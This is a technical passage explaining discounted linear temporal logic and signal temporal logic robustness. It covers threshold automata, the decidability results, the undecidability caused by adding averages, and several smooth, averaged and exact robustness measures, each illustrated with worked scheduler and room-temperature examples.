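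This formula ranks runs the same way whatever η is, because the score always rises as the longest wait gets shorter. The choice of η matters when a formula combines several delays. If urgent requests have the discounting function 0.5^i and ordinary ones 0.9^i, and "and" joins the two requirements, then one step of delay for an urgent request lowers the score more than six steps for an ordinary one, but less than seven.

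As before, the score depends only on the worst request, and unnecessary grants don't lower it. To penalize unnecessary grants, Almagor and colleagues offer a discounted version of the past operator "since". At any step, True Sη request has the value η(k), where k is the number of steps since the last request. If there has been no request, the value is 0. Adding the requirement G(grant → (True Sη request)) lowers the score when a grant comes long after the last request. A scheduler that grants at every step now scores 0 if the first request comes after step 0.

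Discounts can also be nested. Almagor and colleagues consider a disk whose bits flip at random, and a repair procedure that at first causes more errors but fixes more bits the longer it runs. Repairs should therefore start often and last long:

G Fη(init ∧ ¬Fμ terminate).

Here *init* marks the start of a repair and *terminate* its end. Suppose η(i) = 0.99^i and μ(i) = 0.9^i. If a repair starts every 20 steps and lasts 19, the lowest value is 0.99^19 · (1 − 0.9^19), or about 0.71, and occurs just after a start, when the next start is 19 steps away. Starting every 10 steps with repairs lasting 9 gives 0.56, and starting every 40 steps with repairs lasting 39 gives 0.66, so the score is highest for an interval between 10 and 40 steps.

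According to Almagor and colleagues, taking the worst case suits this example because even one very short repair causes many errors. But the formula does not fully capture that harm. If one repair in the 20-step schedule stops after a single step, Fη uses the next good repair instead, and the score falls only to 0.58. The formula treats the short repair as a missing one, although the short repair damaged the disk. Adding G(init → ¬Fμ terminate) would lower the score to 0.1.

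### Why nested "next" operators are not enough

LTL[F] can already lower the value of a late grant by scaling, as in

grant ∨ ▽0.9 X(grant ∨ ▽0.9 X grant).

This formula has value 1 for an immediate grant, 0.9 for a grant one step later and 0.81 for a grant two steps later. Fη grant with η(i) = 0.9^i has the same values in these three cases. But the first formula has value 0 for a grant three or more steps later. As in LTL, adding more X operators only moves this cutoff.

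No LTL[F] formula can solve this problem, because each one has finitely many possible values, while Fη grant has infinitely many: 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Almagor and colleagues also mention "prompt" eventualities, which require some limit on the waiting time without specifying it. These distinguish bounded waits from unbounded ones, but a limit of two steps counts the same as a limit of a thousand.

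### An automaton that raises the threshold

An automaton with one state for each possible value would now be infinite. Almagor and colleagues avoid this by fixing a threshold first. Suppose the question is whether Fη p exceeds 1/2, again with η(i) = 0.9^i. If p holds now, the value is 1 and the answer is yes. If not, the value is 0.9 times the value of Fη p from the next step. That value must therefore exceed 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Every further step without p divides the threshold by 0.9 again:

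| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.05 |

Fη p exceeds 1/2 exactly when p occurs at one of the steps 0 to 6, and the automaton can check this with seven thresholds. If p has not occurred by step 6, the automaton can reject at step 7, because no satisfaction value exceeds 1.

For other discounting functions, the threshold at step i is 1/2 divided by η(i), which eventually passes 1 because η(i) tends to 0. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (Nakagawa and Hasuo, 2014) calls the time after which nothing can change the answer the event horizon. Its distance depends on η. With a starting threshold of 0.001, the automaton has to read 66 steps for 0.9^i and 999 steps for 1/(i + 1).

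For a larger formula, each state of the automaton is an assertion such as "ψ > t" or "ψ < t" about one part ψ. Simple rules break these assertions down:

- "¬ψ > t" becomes "ψ < 1 − t".
- "ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ > t" requires one of the two parts to exceed t, and "ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ > t" requires both to do so.
- "X ψ > t" becomes "ψ > t" at the next step.
- A discounted until divides the threshold by the current weight, as in the table.

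Some rules require several assertions to hold at once, so the automaton is *alternating*, meaning it can follow several branches in parallel and accepts only if all of them succeed.

The disk formula shows how the outer operator's threshold determines the inner one's. Suppose we want Fη(init ∧ ¬Fμ terminate) to exceed 1/2. A repair that starts now must last at least 7 steps. If it starts after 10 steps, the threshold for its quality rises to about 0.55, and it must last at least 8 steps. If it starts after 60 steps, it must last at least 24, and from step 69 on, no repair is long enough. Each possible starting step gives the inner operator a new threshold, but there are only finitely many of these steps. The same holds at every level of nesting, so the whole automaton is finite.

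A threshold of 0 needs separate treatment, because 0 divided by any weight is still 0. For this threshold, the automaton replaces discounted operators with ordinary ones, so "Fη p > 0" becomes F p. This can give the wrong answer for a formula such as G Fη p. If the waits for p grow without bound during a run, the formula's value is 0, but G F p is still true.

The error doesn't change the answer when the question is whether some run exceeds the threshold. If a Büchi automaton accepts some run, it accepts a *lasso*, a run with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. On a lasso the waits can't keep growing, so the replacement is correct there.

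### What the threshold method decides

As with LTL[F], we check a system against a threshold v using the automaton for runs with value below v. Almagor and colleagues use this method to prove that threshold model checking is decidable. For the scheduler, a value of at least 1/2 means that every request gets a grant within six steps. An ordinary LTL formula could also express that deadline, but a single discounted formula covers the deadlines for all thresholds.

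For exponential discounting with rational factors, the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same as for LTL. The automaton in the proof has at most exponentially many states, but after many divisions and subtractions a threshold may be a fraction with exponentially many digits. Almagor and colleagues therefore store the operations that lead to the threshold instead of the fraction, and use a known polynomial-space method to test whether the result has reached 1.

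The alternating automaton must also be converted into an ordinary Büchi automaton. Normally this can require a state for every set of assertions, but many sets contain redundant assertions. If a run must satisfy both "ψ < 0.3" and "ψ < 0.6", the second is redundant because the first implies it. Removing redundant assertions keeps the number of states exponential in the size of the formula.

The method settles whether the value of a system is *at least* v. In 2016, Almagor and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can decide if it is *more than* v. The difficulty is that the values of runs may approach a number without reaching it. Consider a server that must restart at some point, but as late as possible:

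F restart ∧ Gη ¬restart.

If the first restart comes at step i, the value is 1 − 0.9^i. Waiting one more step always raises the value, but never restarting gives 0. The supremum is therefore 1, and no run reaches it.

The article also left open how to compute the exact best value of a formula, because there may be infinitely many values to test.

Almagor and colleagues partially solve the synthesis problem. If some controller keeps every run's score above v, their algorithm finds a finite-state controller that keeps every run's score at v or higher. If the best controllers only reach v exactly, the algorithm may not find one.

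For example, suppose three clients share a resource that only one can use at a time. All three may request it at the same step, and one then has to wait two steps, so no scheduler can guarantee more than 0.81. A scheduler that serves the clients in turn guarantees exactly 0.81. The algorithm may find nothing with a threshold of 0.81, but it is certain to find an optimal scheduler with a threshold of 0.8, because this formula has no values between 0.8 and 0.81.

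### Approximating the best value

Repeated threshold questions can narrow down the best value to any desired precision. The algorithm first checks whether any run scores above 1/2, then checks 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of 1/1024.

Almagor and colleagues also describe a method that replaces η(i) with 0 wherever η(i) is at most a small number ε. This changes a formula's value by less than ε times the formula's size. With η(i) = 0.9^i and ε = 0.01, the weights stay the same up to step 43 and are 0 afterwards. The scheduler's formula has only one discounted operator, so its value changes by less than 0.01.

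After the cutoff, every discounted operator covers only a fixed number of steps, so scaling and nested X ("next") operators can express it. The algorithms for LTL[F] then find the exact best value of the new formula, for both model checking and synthesis. Nested X operators can therefore approximate discounting to any precision, though they cannot reproduce it exactly. But the formulas may become long. With the same ε, a discount factor of 0.999 requires more than 4,600 nested operators.

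### Why adding an average makes model checking undecidable

Adding the averages of LTL[F] to discounted LTL would let us weigh, for example, the speed of a response against its quality. However, Almagor and colleagues prove that this makes threshold model checking undecidable, even with a single discounting function and the plain average x ⊕ y = (x + y)/2.

The automaton fails when averages are combined with discounting. To check that the larger of two values exceeds 1/2, it only has to check that one of them does. To check that their average exceeds 1/2, it has to consider pairs of values, such as 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. In LTL[F] it can choose from finitely many pairs, but with discounting there may be infinitely many. This explains only why this method fails. The proof rules out every other method too, by using the average to compare two numbers of any size.

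**Comparing two counts.** Take a run that has *a* at its first i steps, *b* at the next j steps and the separator # at every step after that. Two formulas turn these counts into values:

- CountA = a Uη ¬a has value η(i), because *a* first fails after i steps.
- CountB = a U (¬a ∧ (b Uη ¬b)) skips the *a*s and has value η(j).

(The published version of CountB leaves out "¬a". Without it, the outer until can stop at step 0 if the run begins with *a*. Since *b* is false there, the value would be η(0) whatever j is.)

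Now combine them:

(CountA ⊕ ¬CountB) ∧ (¬CountA ⊕ CountB).

The first average is (η(i) + 1 − η(j))/2, and the second is (1 − η(i) + η(j))/2. The smaller of the two is

1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2.

Since η is strictly decreasing, this value is 1/2 if i = j and less than 1/2 otherwise. With η(i) = 0.9^i, counts of 3 and 3 give 0.5, counts of 3 and 4 give about 0.464, and counts of 100 and 101 give about 0.4999987.

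**Writing a computation as a run.** A *two-counter machine* is a simple program with two counters, x and y, that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. Each command adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, jumps to another line, jumps depending on whether a counter is 0, or halts. No algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

Here is the example that Almagor and colleagues use:

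1. Add 1 to x.
2. If x = 0, go to line 6; otherwise go to line 3.
3. Add 1 to y.
4. Subtract 1 from x.
5. Go to line 2.
6. Subtract 1 from y.
7. Halt.

A run can record the computation by listing, for each command, its line number, as many x's as the first counter holds, as many y's as the second holds, and a separator. For this machine, the record is

1# 2x# 3x# 4xy# 5y# 2y# 6y# 7#

with separators repeating forever afterwards.

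Ordinary LTL can check that the record begins at line 1 with both counters at 0, that each line number correctly follows the previous one, and that the machine halts with both counters at 0. (One can always add commands that empty the counters before halting.) Each of these checks gives 1 or 0.

Because the counters can become arbitrarily large, LTL alone cannot check that they change correctly from one block to the next. The comparison formula handles this check. When a counter should stay the same, the formula compares its two counts directly. When it should change by 1, an extra X makes one of the counts start one lower.

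The formula φ joins all the checks with "and". A correct record of a halting computation has value 1/2. A record with a wrong line number has value 0, and one with a wrong count has a value below 1/2. So some run reaches 1/2 if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decided whether any run reaches 1/2 would also decide whether the machine halts, which is impossible.

**From single runs to systems.** Model checking requires one more step, because the value of a system is the infimum of the values of its runs. For the system that can produce every run, the lowest value of ¬φ is 1/2 if the machine halts. If it doesn't halt, the infimum can still be 1/2, because false records may contain errors only where the counters are very large, and the values of ¬φ on these records can come arbitrarily close to 1/2.

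To separate the two, Almagor and colleagues take the maximum of ¬φ and a second formula, whose value is 1/2 plus half the weight of the largest count in the run. If the machine halts, its counters stay below some limit. A correct record then scores above 1/2 on the second formula by at least a fixed margin. A false record does the same on ¬φ, because its first error occurs while the counts are still small. The infimum is therefore more than 1/2. If the machine never halts and the errors can occur at ever larger counts, both values approach 1/2 and the infimum is 1/2. Deciding whether the infimum exceeds 1/2 would again settle whether the machine halts. A similar construction works for deciding whether the value of a system is at least a given threshold.

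The operators for scaling, necessity and confidence do not cause this problem because each has only one input, so the automaton can adjust the threshold. Scaling adds no expressive power, since a discounted until can express it. The formula False Uη φ has the value η(0) · φ because False rules out every later step.

### Where averages remain computable

Near-optimal runs can still be computed when the logic includes averages. Nakagawa and Hasuo look for a system run whose value lies within a chosen margin of the supremum. Averages make threshold questions undecidable, which rules out finding such a run by asking those questions repeatedly, as one could without averages. Nakagawa and Hasuo instead use an automaton with values between 0 and 1 and search it directly for a good run. Their method works for any continuous, monotone functions, including the average.

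This is consistent with the undecidability result, because that proof depends on telling 0.5 from 0.4999987, or from values even closer to 0.5, and a margin makes that unnecessary. Nakagawa and Hasuo give the example Fη φ ⊕ Gμ ¬ψ, which balances reaching φ soon against avoiding ψ for as long as possible. Their experiments with a prototype suggest that averages add substantially to the computation required.

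The discounted branching-time logic of De Alfaro and colleagues also allows averages, and model checking still takes only polynomial time. Every part of a formula has a single value at each state of the system, so an algorithm can work state by state and compute averages with simple arithmetic. In discounted LTL, a formula has a value on each run instead, and a system may have infinitely many runs. But the branching-time logic is less expressive. It can't ensure that both counts in the comparison formula come from the same run, because each temporal operator comes with its own "on all runs" or "on some run".

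A designer may also want to average over time, so that one long wait doesn't determine the scheduler's whole score. *Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) defines operators for this, but they make every variant of satisfiability and model checking undecidable.

Even a true-or-false operator for frequencies can make a logic undecidable. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) adds to LTL an operator for properties that hold at half of the positions. Satisfiability and model checking are already undecidable when F is the only other temporal operator.

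More limited uses of averages can remain decidable. *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2011) extends LTL with assertions that a variable's long-run average over the whole run is at least some constant. Model checking the extended logic is decidable, but its formulas are again only true or false.

### Discounting towards a value other than 0

The value of Fη p approaches 0 as p takes longer to occur, which suits requirements like answering a request. For an optional task, a designer may prefer a different limit. Almagor and colleagues therefore define a version of until in which the weight that η removes goes to a chosen number z. If the task happens after i steps, the corresponding "eventually" has the value

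η(i) · 1 + (1 − η(i)) · z.

Almagor and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that may run a defragmentation tool when doing so doesn't delay other processes. With z = 1/2 and η(i) = 0.9^i, running the tool immediately gives 1, running it after five steps gives about 0.80, and never running it gives 1/2. They interpret 1/2 as neutral, so running the tool counts as a bonus. They also suggest a limit of 3/4 for an optimistic designer who expects a system to improve as it runs.

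The threshold method still works. If z = 1/2 and the threshold is 0.7, the tool must run at one of the steps 0 to 8. When the threshold equals z, the automaton uses an ordinary until instead, because running the tool at any step, however late, raises the value above z.

A task that is never done also scores the limit, z. With z = 3/4, a scheduler that ignores a request forever still scores 3/4, so such a limit is unsuitable for anything the system must do.

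The bonus also disappears when "and" joins it to the main requirement, because "and" takes the minimum, and 1/2 is not a neutral value for the minimum. If the other processes score 0.9 and the tool never runs, the result is min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5, so leaving out an optional task lowers the score. A weighted average, with weight 0.9 on the processes and 0.1 on Fη defrag, would give 0.81 without the tool and up to 0.91 with it. Combining averaging with discounting rules out exact threshold checking in general, but the method of Nakagawa and Hasuo can still find a near-optimal run.

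## Scoring a temperature signal by its margin: signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) grades how far a measured quantity, such as a temperature, is on the right or wrong side of its limit, whereas discounted LTL grades how long something takes. Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check recorded and simulated signals, and at first its formulas were only true or false. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the score, now called robustness, for a closely related logic. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, reformulated it for STL.

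Fainekos and Pappas start with two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One rises well above 10 and the other barely exceeds it, so a little noise makes the second signal violate the rule.

### From inequalities to a score

The atoms of STL are inequalities of the form f(x) > 0 or f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the system. For example, "the temperature is above 20 degrees" becomes T − 20 > 0. The temporal operators have time bounds, so F[0,3] p means that p holds at some time within the next three time units, and G[0,3] p means that p holds throughout that period. STL allows continuous time, but the examples here use one reading per step.

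The robustness of a formula at step t follows from that of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | the value of f at step t |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of the two |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of the two |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of φ over steps t + a to t + b |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of φ over the same steps |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum over steps i from t + a to t + b of: min(φ₂ at i, φ₁ at each of the steps t to i − 1) |

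This is the min/max reading of LTL on a different scale. Values can be any real number, and "not" changes the sign of a value instead of subtracting it from 1.

Here are four temperature readings and their margins above 20 degrees:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 19.5 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.2 |
| Margin | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

"Always above 20", or G[0,3](T > 20), scores −0.5, the lowest margin. "Eventually above 20", or F[0,3](T > 20), scores 1.0, the highest. Operators can be nested, as in F[0,1] G[0,2](T > 20), which requires the room to get above 20 within one step and stay there for two more. The inner formula scores −0.5 from step 0 and 0.2 from step 1, and the whole formula takes the higher score, 0.2.

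Donzé and Maler's algorithm works up from the inequalities in the same way, and its running time grows only linearly with the size of the formula. The running time of the only other tool they knew of seemed to grow exponentially in some cases.

A larger margin doesn't necessarily mean a more comfortable room, so a designer might add an upper limit of 24 degrees to "always above 20". The score is then highest when the temperature stays at exactly 22 degrees, even if the designer considers every temperature from 21 to 23 equally good.

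### What the sign and the size guarantee

Robustness is *sound*, meaning that a formula is true if its score is positive and false if its score is negative. A score of 0 can mean either. At exactly 20 degrees, "T ≥ 20" is true and "T > 20" is false, but both score 0. Donzé and Maler count 0 as satisfied, which works for "T ≥ 20" but not for its negation, "T < 20", which also scores 0 but is false. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring a score of at least some fixed positive number.

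If a run's score r is not 0, changing the value of every f by less than |r| at every step leaves the verdict the same. Fainekos and Pappas picture this as a tube around the signal, where every signal inside the tube gets the same verdict. In the example, "eventually above 20" scores 1.0, so it remains true even if each reading is wrong by up to 0.9 degrees. "Always above 20" scores −0.5, so errors of 0.4 degrees can't make it true.

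This is useful for simulations. If a simulated room scores 1.0 and the real room always stays within 0.8 degrees of the simulation, the real room satisfies the formula too.

The actual tolerance may be larger than the score. Fainekos and Pappas define robustness as the distance from the signal to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. Calculating this distance requires the set of all signals that satisfy the formula, which is rarely practical, so the rules in the table give a lower bound instead. In one of their examples, adapted here to room temperatures, the room stays at 20 degrees and the temperature must always be either between 19 and 22 or between 18 and 21. Each range has a margin of 1, so the rule scores max(1, 1) = 1. But the two ranges together cover everything between 18 and 22, so the temperature can drift by almost 2 degrees without breaking the rule.

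The gap between the score and the true distance can be infinite. "Always at least 20 or at most 20" is true of every signal, so no signal is any finite distance from violating it, yet it scores 0 if the room stays at 20. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score equals the true distance when a run satisfies a formula built only from atoms, "and" and "always". The same holds when a run violates a formula built only from atoms, "or" and "eventually".

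Readings at separate steps can also miss a drop in temperature between them. According to *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), most work on optimisation with STL evaluates the signal only on a finite grid of times. A margin can guarantee that the limit holds between readings if the signal changes slowly enough. In the example, the last three readings are all at least 0.2 degrees above the limit. If the temperature always stays less than 0.2 degrees from the nearest reading, the room stays above 20 throughout that period.

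### What min and max discard

Under the rule "always above 20", a run with margins of −0.5, 2, 2 and 2 gets the same score, −0.5, as a run with a margin of −0.5 at every step. The room is too cold for a quarter of the readings in the first run and for all of them in the second.

"Eventually" has a similar problem, because its score depends only on the signal's highest value. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that should become positive within some interval. One is positive for much of the interval, one has a short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three have the same peak, so they get the same score. A slight delay would make the third signal miss the deadline, but its score doesn't reflect this risk.

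The loss also affects a controller that tries to maximise robustness. In the first run, only the reading of 19.5 degrees affects the score, so the controller gains nothing by changing the others. In the second run, raising any one reading alone does not change the score, because the other three still have a margin of −0.5, so the controller has to raise all four together.

Replacing the minimum with the mean separates the two runs, but the mean is not sound. The first run now scores (−0.5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.375, which is positive although the room broke the rule. The mean can also give a negative score to a run that satisfies an "eventually" rule. For example, readings of 21, 19, 19 and 19 degrees satisfy "eventually above 20", but their mean margin is −0.5.

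### Three requirements that conflict

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, compare robustness measures by how much they help a learning algorithm that uses the score as a reward. Such an algorithm benefits if each small improvement raises the score. This is hard to reconcile with two other properties that one would expect of "and":

- *Repetition.* "p and p" has the same score as p.
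- *Regrouping.* "(p and q) and r" has the same score as "p and (q and r)".
- *Responsiveness.* If p and q have equal scores, a small increase in either one raises the score of "p and q".

No smooth operator has all three properties. Suppose p and q have equal scores, and let s₁ and s₂ be the rates at which the score of "p and q" rises with the scores of p and q. If both scores rise by the same small amount, repetition requires the score of "p and q" to rise by that amount too, so s₁ + s₂ = 1.

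By regrouping, "p and (p and q)" has the same score as "(p and p) and q", and by repetition that has the same score as "p and q". Raising q changes the score of "p and q" at the rate s₂. It changes the score of "p and (p and q)" at the rate s₂ · s₂, because the change passes through "and" twice. The two rates must be equal, so s₂² = s₂, and s₂ is either 0 or 1. If s₂ is 0, the total does not change with q. If s₂ is 1, then s₁ is 0 and the total does not change with p.

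The minimum satisfies repetition and regrouping but is not responsive, so a designer who wants a responsive score has to give up repetition or regrouping.

### Smooth approximations

Pant, Abbas and Mangharam proposed a smooth version of robustness in 2017. It replaces the maximum and minimum of the scores a₁, …, aₙ with *log-sum-exp* functions:

- smooth max = (1/β) · log(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₙ))
- smooth min = −(1/β) · log(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₙ))

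The exponentials make the most extreme score count most, and a larger β strengthens this effect. As β grows, the two functions approach the ordinary max and min. This is how they score "always above 20" for the two runs:

| Score | Margins −0.5, 2, 2, 2 | Margins −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mean | 1.375 | −0.50 |
| Smooth min, β = 1 | −0.72 | −1.89 |
| Smooth min, β = 10 | −0.50 | −0.64 |

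With the smooth min, the second run scores lower than the first, and every reading has some influence on the score. Grouping the margins differently still doesn't change the result, but repeating a margin now does, so four margins of −0.5 combine to −0.64 rather than −0.5.

The smooth min is never above the true minimum, so it errs on the safe side, but the smooth max can exceed the true maximum and give a false formula a positive score. Suppose all four readings are 19.9. "Eventually above 20" is false, but with β = 10 its score is −0.1 + log(4)/10, or about 0.04. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Han, Verhagen and Tumova, 2025) therefore describes the log-sum-exp version as smooth but not sound.

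They also analyse a sound variant. It keeps the smooth min but replaces the smooth max with a weighted average,

(a₁e^(ka₁) + … + aₙe^(kaₙ)) / (e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₙ)),

where k has the role of β. An average can't exceed the largest of its inputs, so a positive score now always means satisfaction. The price is that some good runs fail. If all four readings are 20.1, "always above 20" is true, but with k = 10 the smooth min gives 0.1 − log(4)/10, or about −0.04. An optimiser that has to keep the score positive would reject this run.

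Han and colleagues prove that the smooth min of two or more scores is strictly below the true minimum for every k. A larger k reduces the gap, but it also makes the exponentials grow so quickly that the computation can become unstable.

### Averages that keep the sign

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use averages without letting good readings cancel bad ones. Each margin is first scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The score of "and" or "always" then depends on whether every part is positive:

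- If so, it is ((1 + a₁) · … · (1 + aₙ))^(1/n) − 1, a shifted geometric mean.
- If not, it is the sum of the negative scores divided by n. The positive scores count as 0.

"Or" and "eventually" mirror this. If at least one part has a positive score, the overall score is the sum of the positive scores divided by n. Otherwise it is 1 − ((1 − a₁) · … · (1 − aₙ))^(1/n).

Dividing the temperature margins by 10 brings them into range. The run with one cold reading then scores −0.05/4 = −0.0125, and the run with four cold readings scores −0.05. Both scores are negative, as they should be, and the second is lower.

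However, the score no longer measures how much disturbance a run tolerates. Readings of 19.99, 22, 22 and 22 score just below 0. Raising the first reading to 20.01 makes every margin positive, and the score jumps to about 0.147. That room is a hundredth of a degree from breaking the rule, yet it scores higher than a room that stays at 21.4 degrees, which scores 0.14 and could cool by more than a degree before breaking the rule.

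With these averages, "p and p" scores the same as p, but regrouping a formula can change its score even though the result is logically equivalent. Let p score −0.4, and let q and r each score 0.2. Then "p and (q and r)" scores −0.2, but "(p and q) and r" scores −0.1, because p's violation is averaged twice. A designer who puts brackets around a group of rules for readability may therefore change their weight.

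"Eventually" also changes its meaning slightly, because every reading above the limit now adds to the score. This suits a room that should be warm for as long as possible, but it rewards unnecessary heating if the room only needs to be warm once. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers using Adaptive Experiment* (2021) uses this measure in robot testing to get a single number that reflects both space and time. For signals in continuous time, *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) replaces the sums and products with integral means.

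*Generalised means* offer a way to adjust the influence of the worst reading. For non-negative numbers a₁, …, aₙ, the generalised mean with exponent p is

((a₁^p + … + aₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the generalised mean is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. We can apply it to the shortfalls below 20 degrees, counting readings above 20 as 0. The run with one cold reading has shortfalls of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Their generalised mean is 0.125 for p = 1, 0.25 for p = 2 and about 0.44 for p = 10. The run with four cold readings gives 0.5 for every p. Raising p therefore shifts the emphasis from how often the room is too cold to how cold it gets. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) builds smooth scores from generalised means.

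### Robustness in time

All of these scores measure margins in degrees, so none of them measures directly how close a run comes to missing a deadline. Donzé and Maler define *time robustness* for this purpose. For an inequality p at step t, the left time robustness is

± the largest d for which the truth value of p stays the same from step t − d to step t,

with a plus sign if p is true and a minus sign if it is false. The right time robustness looks ahead from t to t + d instead. Formulas then combine these numbers with min and max as before.

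Two rooms start at 19 degrees under the rule "above 20 within four steps". The first reaches 22 at step 1 and stays there, and the second reaches 22 only at step 4. Both have an ordinary robustness of 2. By step 4, the first room has been above 20 for three steps, so its left time robustness is 3. The second room's left time robustness is 0, and any delay would break the rule.

In general, a left time robustness of s means that the verdict stays the same if the signal crosses its limits later by less than s. Right time robustness is the equivalent measure for crossings that come earlier.

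Time robustness doesn't reward speed the way discounting does. A room that is above 20 only at step 1 has a left time robustness of 0, the same as the room that warms up at the last moment. With the discounting function 0.9^i, "eventually above 20" would score 0.9 for the early room and about 0.66 for the late one. The early room's score of 0 is also cautious, because delaying its whole run by three steps would still meet the deadline.

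A formula is true if its time robustness is positive and false if it is negative, but a score of 0 again doesn't settle which. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a formula is true at one step and false at another and scores 0 at both. Rodionova and colleagues also point out that time robustness is neither continuous nor smooth. A tiny change in temperature can move a reading across the limit and change the count by several steps. Gradient methods therefore can't maximise it, so Rodionova and colleagues instead use integer variables that count the steps.

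Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of robustness by measuring how long a signal keeps a chosen margin. In the original four readings, the temperature is above 20 at step 1 and stays above 20 for two more steps, but it stays at least 0.3 degrees above 20 for only one more step. A designer can therefore trade tolerance in temperature against tolerance in time.

### Keeping the exact score

Robustness is hard to optimise partly because min and max have sharp corners, where gradients are undefined. Smooth approximations round off the corners but change the score. Han and colleagues instead keep the exact score and add variables to the optimisation problem. Their method uses two facts:

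- The minimum of several scores is at least δ if and only if each of them is at least δ.
- The maximum is at least δ if and only if some weighted average of the scores is at least δ. The weights λ₁, …, λₙ must be non-negative and add up to 1.

The second fact holds because no weighted average exceeds the largest score, and putting all the weight on the largest score gives an average equal to it. In the first example, the margins are −0.5, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.2. The weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 give an average of 1.0, which shows that "eventually above 20" scores at least 1.0.

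Applying these rules throughout a formula replaces every min and max with smooth constraints, and the solver chooses the weights together with the run. The new problem has exactly the same satisfying runs and the same best possible score. The number of extra variables grows linearly with the size of the formula written out over all time steps. Han and colleagues report better results than with the sound approximation, and similar running times in most cases. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adopts the method to avoid approximation error.

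A solver may still fail to find the best run, because most solvers for such problems improve a starting guess step by step. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues give an example in which a system can move to any position between −1 and 1 and has to end within 0.5 of either 2 or −1. The first goal is out of reach, and the second is easy to satisfy at −0.5. But at any position above 0.5, the first goal has the better margin, so a solver that starts there can move towards it and get stuck at 1, where both goals fail. Starting with all the weight on the second goal does not necessarily help, because the solver can move the weight back.

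The ordinary maximum has the same trap, since moving left from position 1 lowers the score at first. Smoothing out the sharp corners still leaves a choice between the goals.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues therefore make the choice explicit by listing sets of inequalities that would each be enough to satisfy the formula. They rank the sets with a smooth approximation, then solve a separate problem for each set in order until one works. A poor ranking makes the search slower but doesn't exclude any solutions.

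They tested this on simulated vehicles that had to register at a charging station and then reach a goal without colliding. With three vehicles, the ranked search succeeded, but the reformulation of Han and colleagues failed from both starting guesses because it steered one vehicle towards a station that the vehicle couldn't use. With eight vehicles, the ranked search took about 135 seconds, while a solver with integer variables found a solution within 10,000 seconds in only one of ten runs. When they varied the positions in the eight-vehicle problem ten times, the first set on the list failed in five cases, but the search never had to try more than six sets.

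An exact reformulation makes robustness easier to optimise but no more informative, because the room with one cold reading still gets the same score as the room with four.

### The choice of units

Robustness compares margins that may be in different units. Suppose a room must always be above 20 degrees and below 60% humidity. Here are the smallest margins in two runs:

| | Temperature margin | Humidity margin |
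|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.5 degrees | 3 percentage points |
| Run B | 0.8 degrees | 1 percentage point |

With humidity in percentage points, A scores min(0.5, 3) = 0.5 and B scores min(0.8, 1) = 0.8, so B is better. If we write humidity as a fraction, A scores min(0.5, 0.03) = 0.03 and B scores min(0.8, 0.01) = 0.01, so A is better. The ranking changes because temperature determines both scores in the first case and humidity does in the second.

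Multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change whether it holds, so the verdicts stay the same. The ranking changes because the minimum treats one degree as equal to one unit of humidity, whatever that unit is. The guarantee about disturbances also depends on the units. A score of 0.5 allows for changes of less than 0.5 in every f, which is half a degree for temperature but either half a percentage point or 50 percentage points for humidity, depending on whether humidity is recorded as a percentage or a fraction.

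Fainekos and Pappas's distance-based definition removes part of the problem. Rewriting T − 20 > 0 as 2T − 40 > 0 doubles the score under Donzé and Maler's definition, but the distance to the limit stays the same. With several quantities, the designer still has to choose how to measure distance across them.

One sensible choice is to divide each margin by the sensor's typical error. Suppose the thermometer is accurate to 0.2 degrees and the humidity sensor to 2 percentage points. Run A then scores min(2.5, 1.5) = 1.5, and run B scores min(4, 0.5) = 0.5. A score above 1 means errors within these limits can't change the verdict, so we can trust the verdict for A but not for B. A designer who cares more about comfort than sensor errors might choose a different scale, or set weights from people's preferences.

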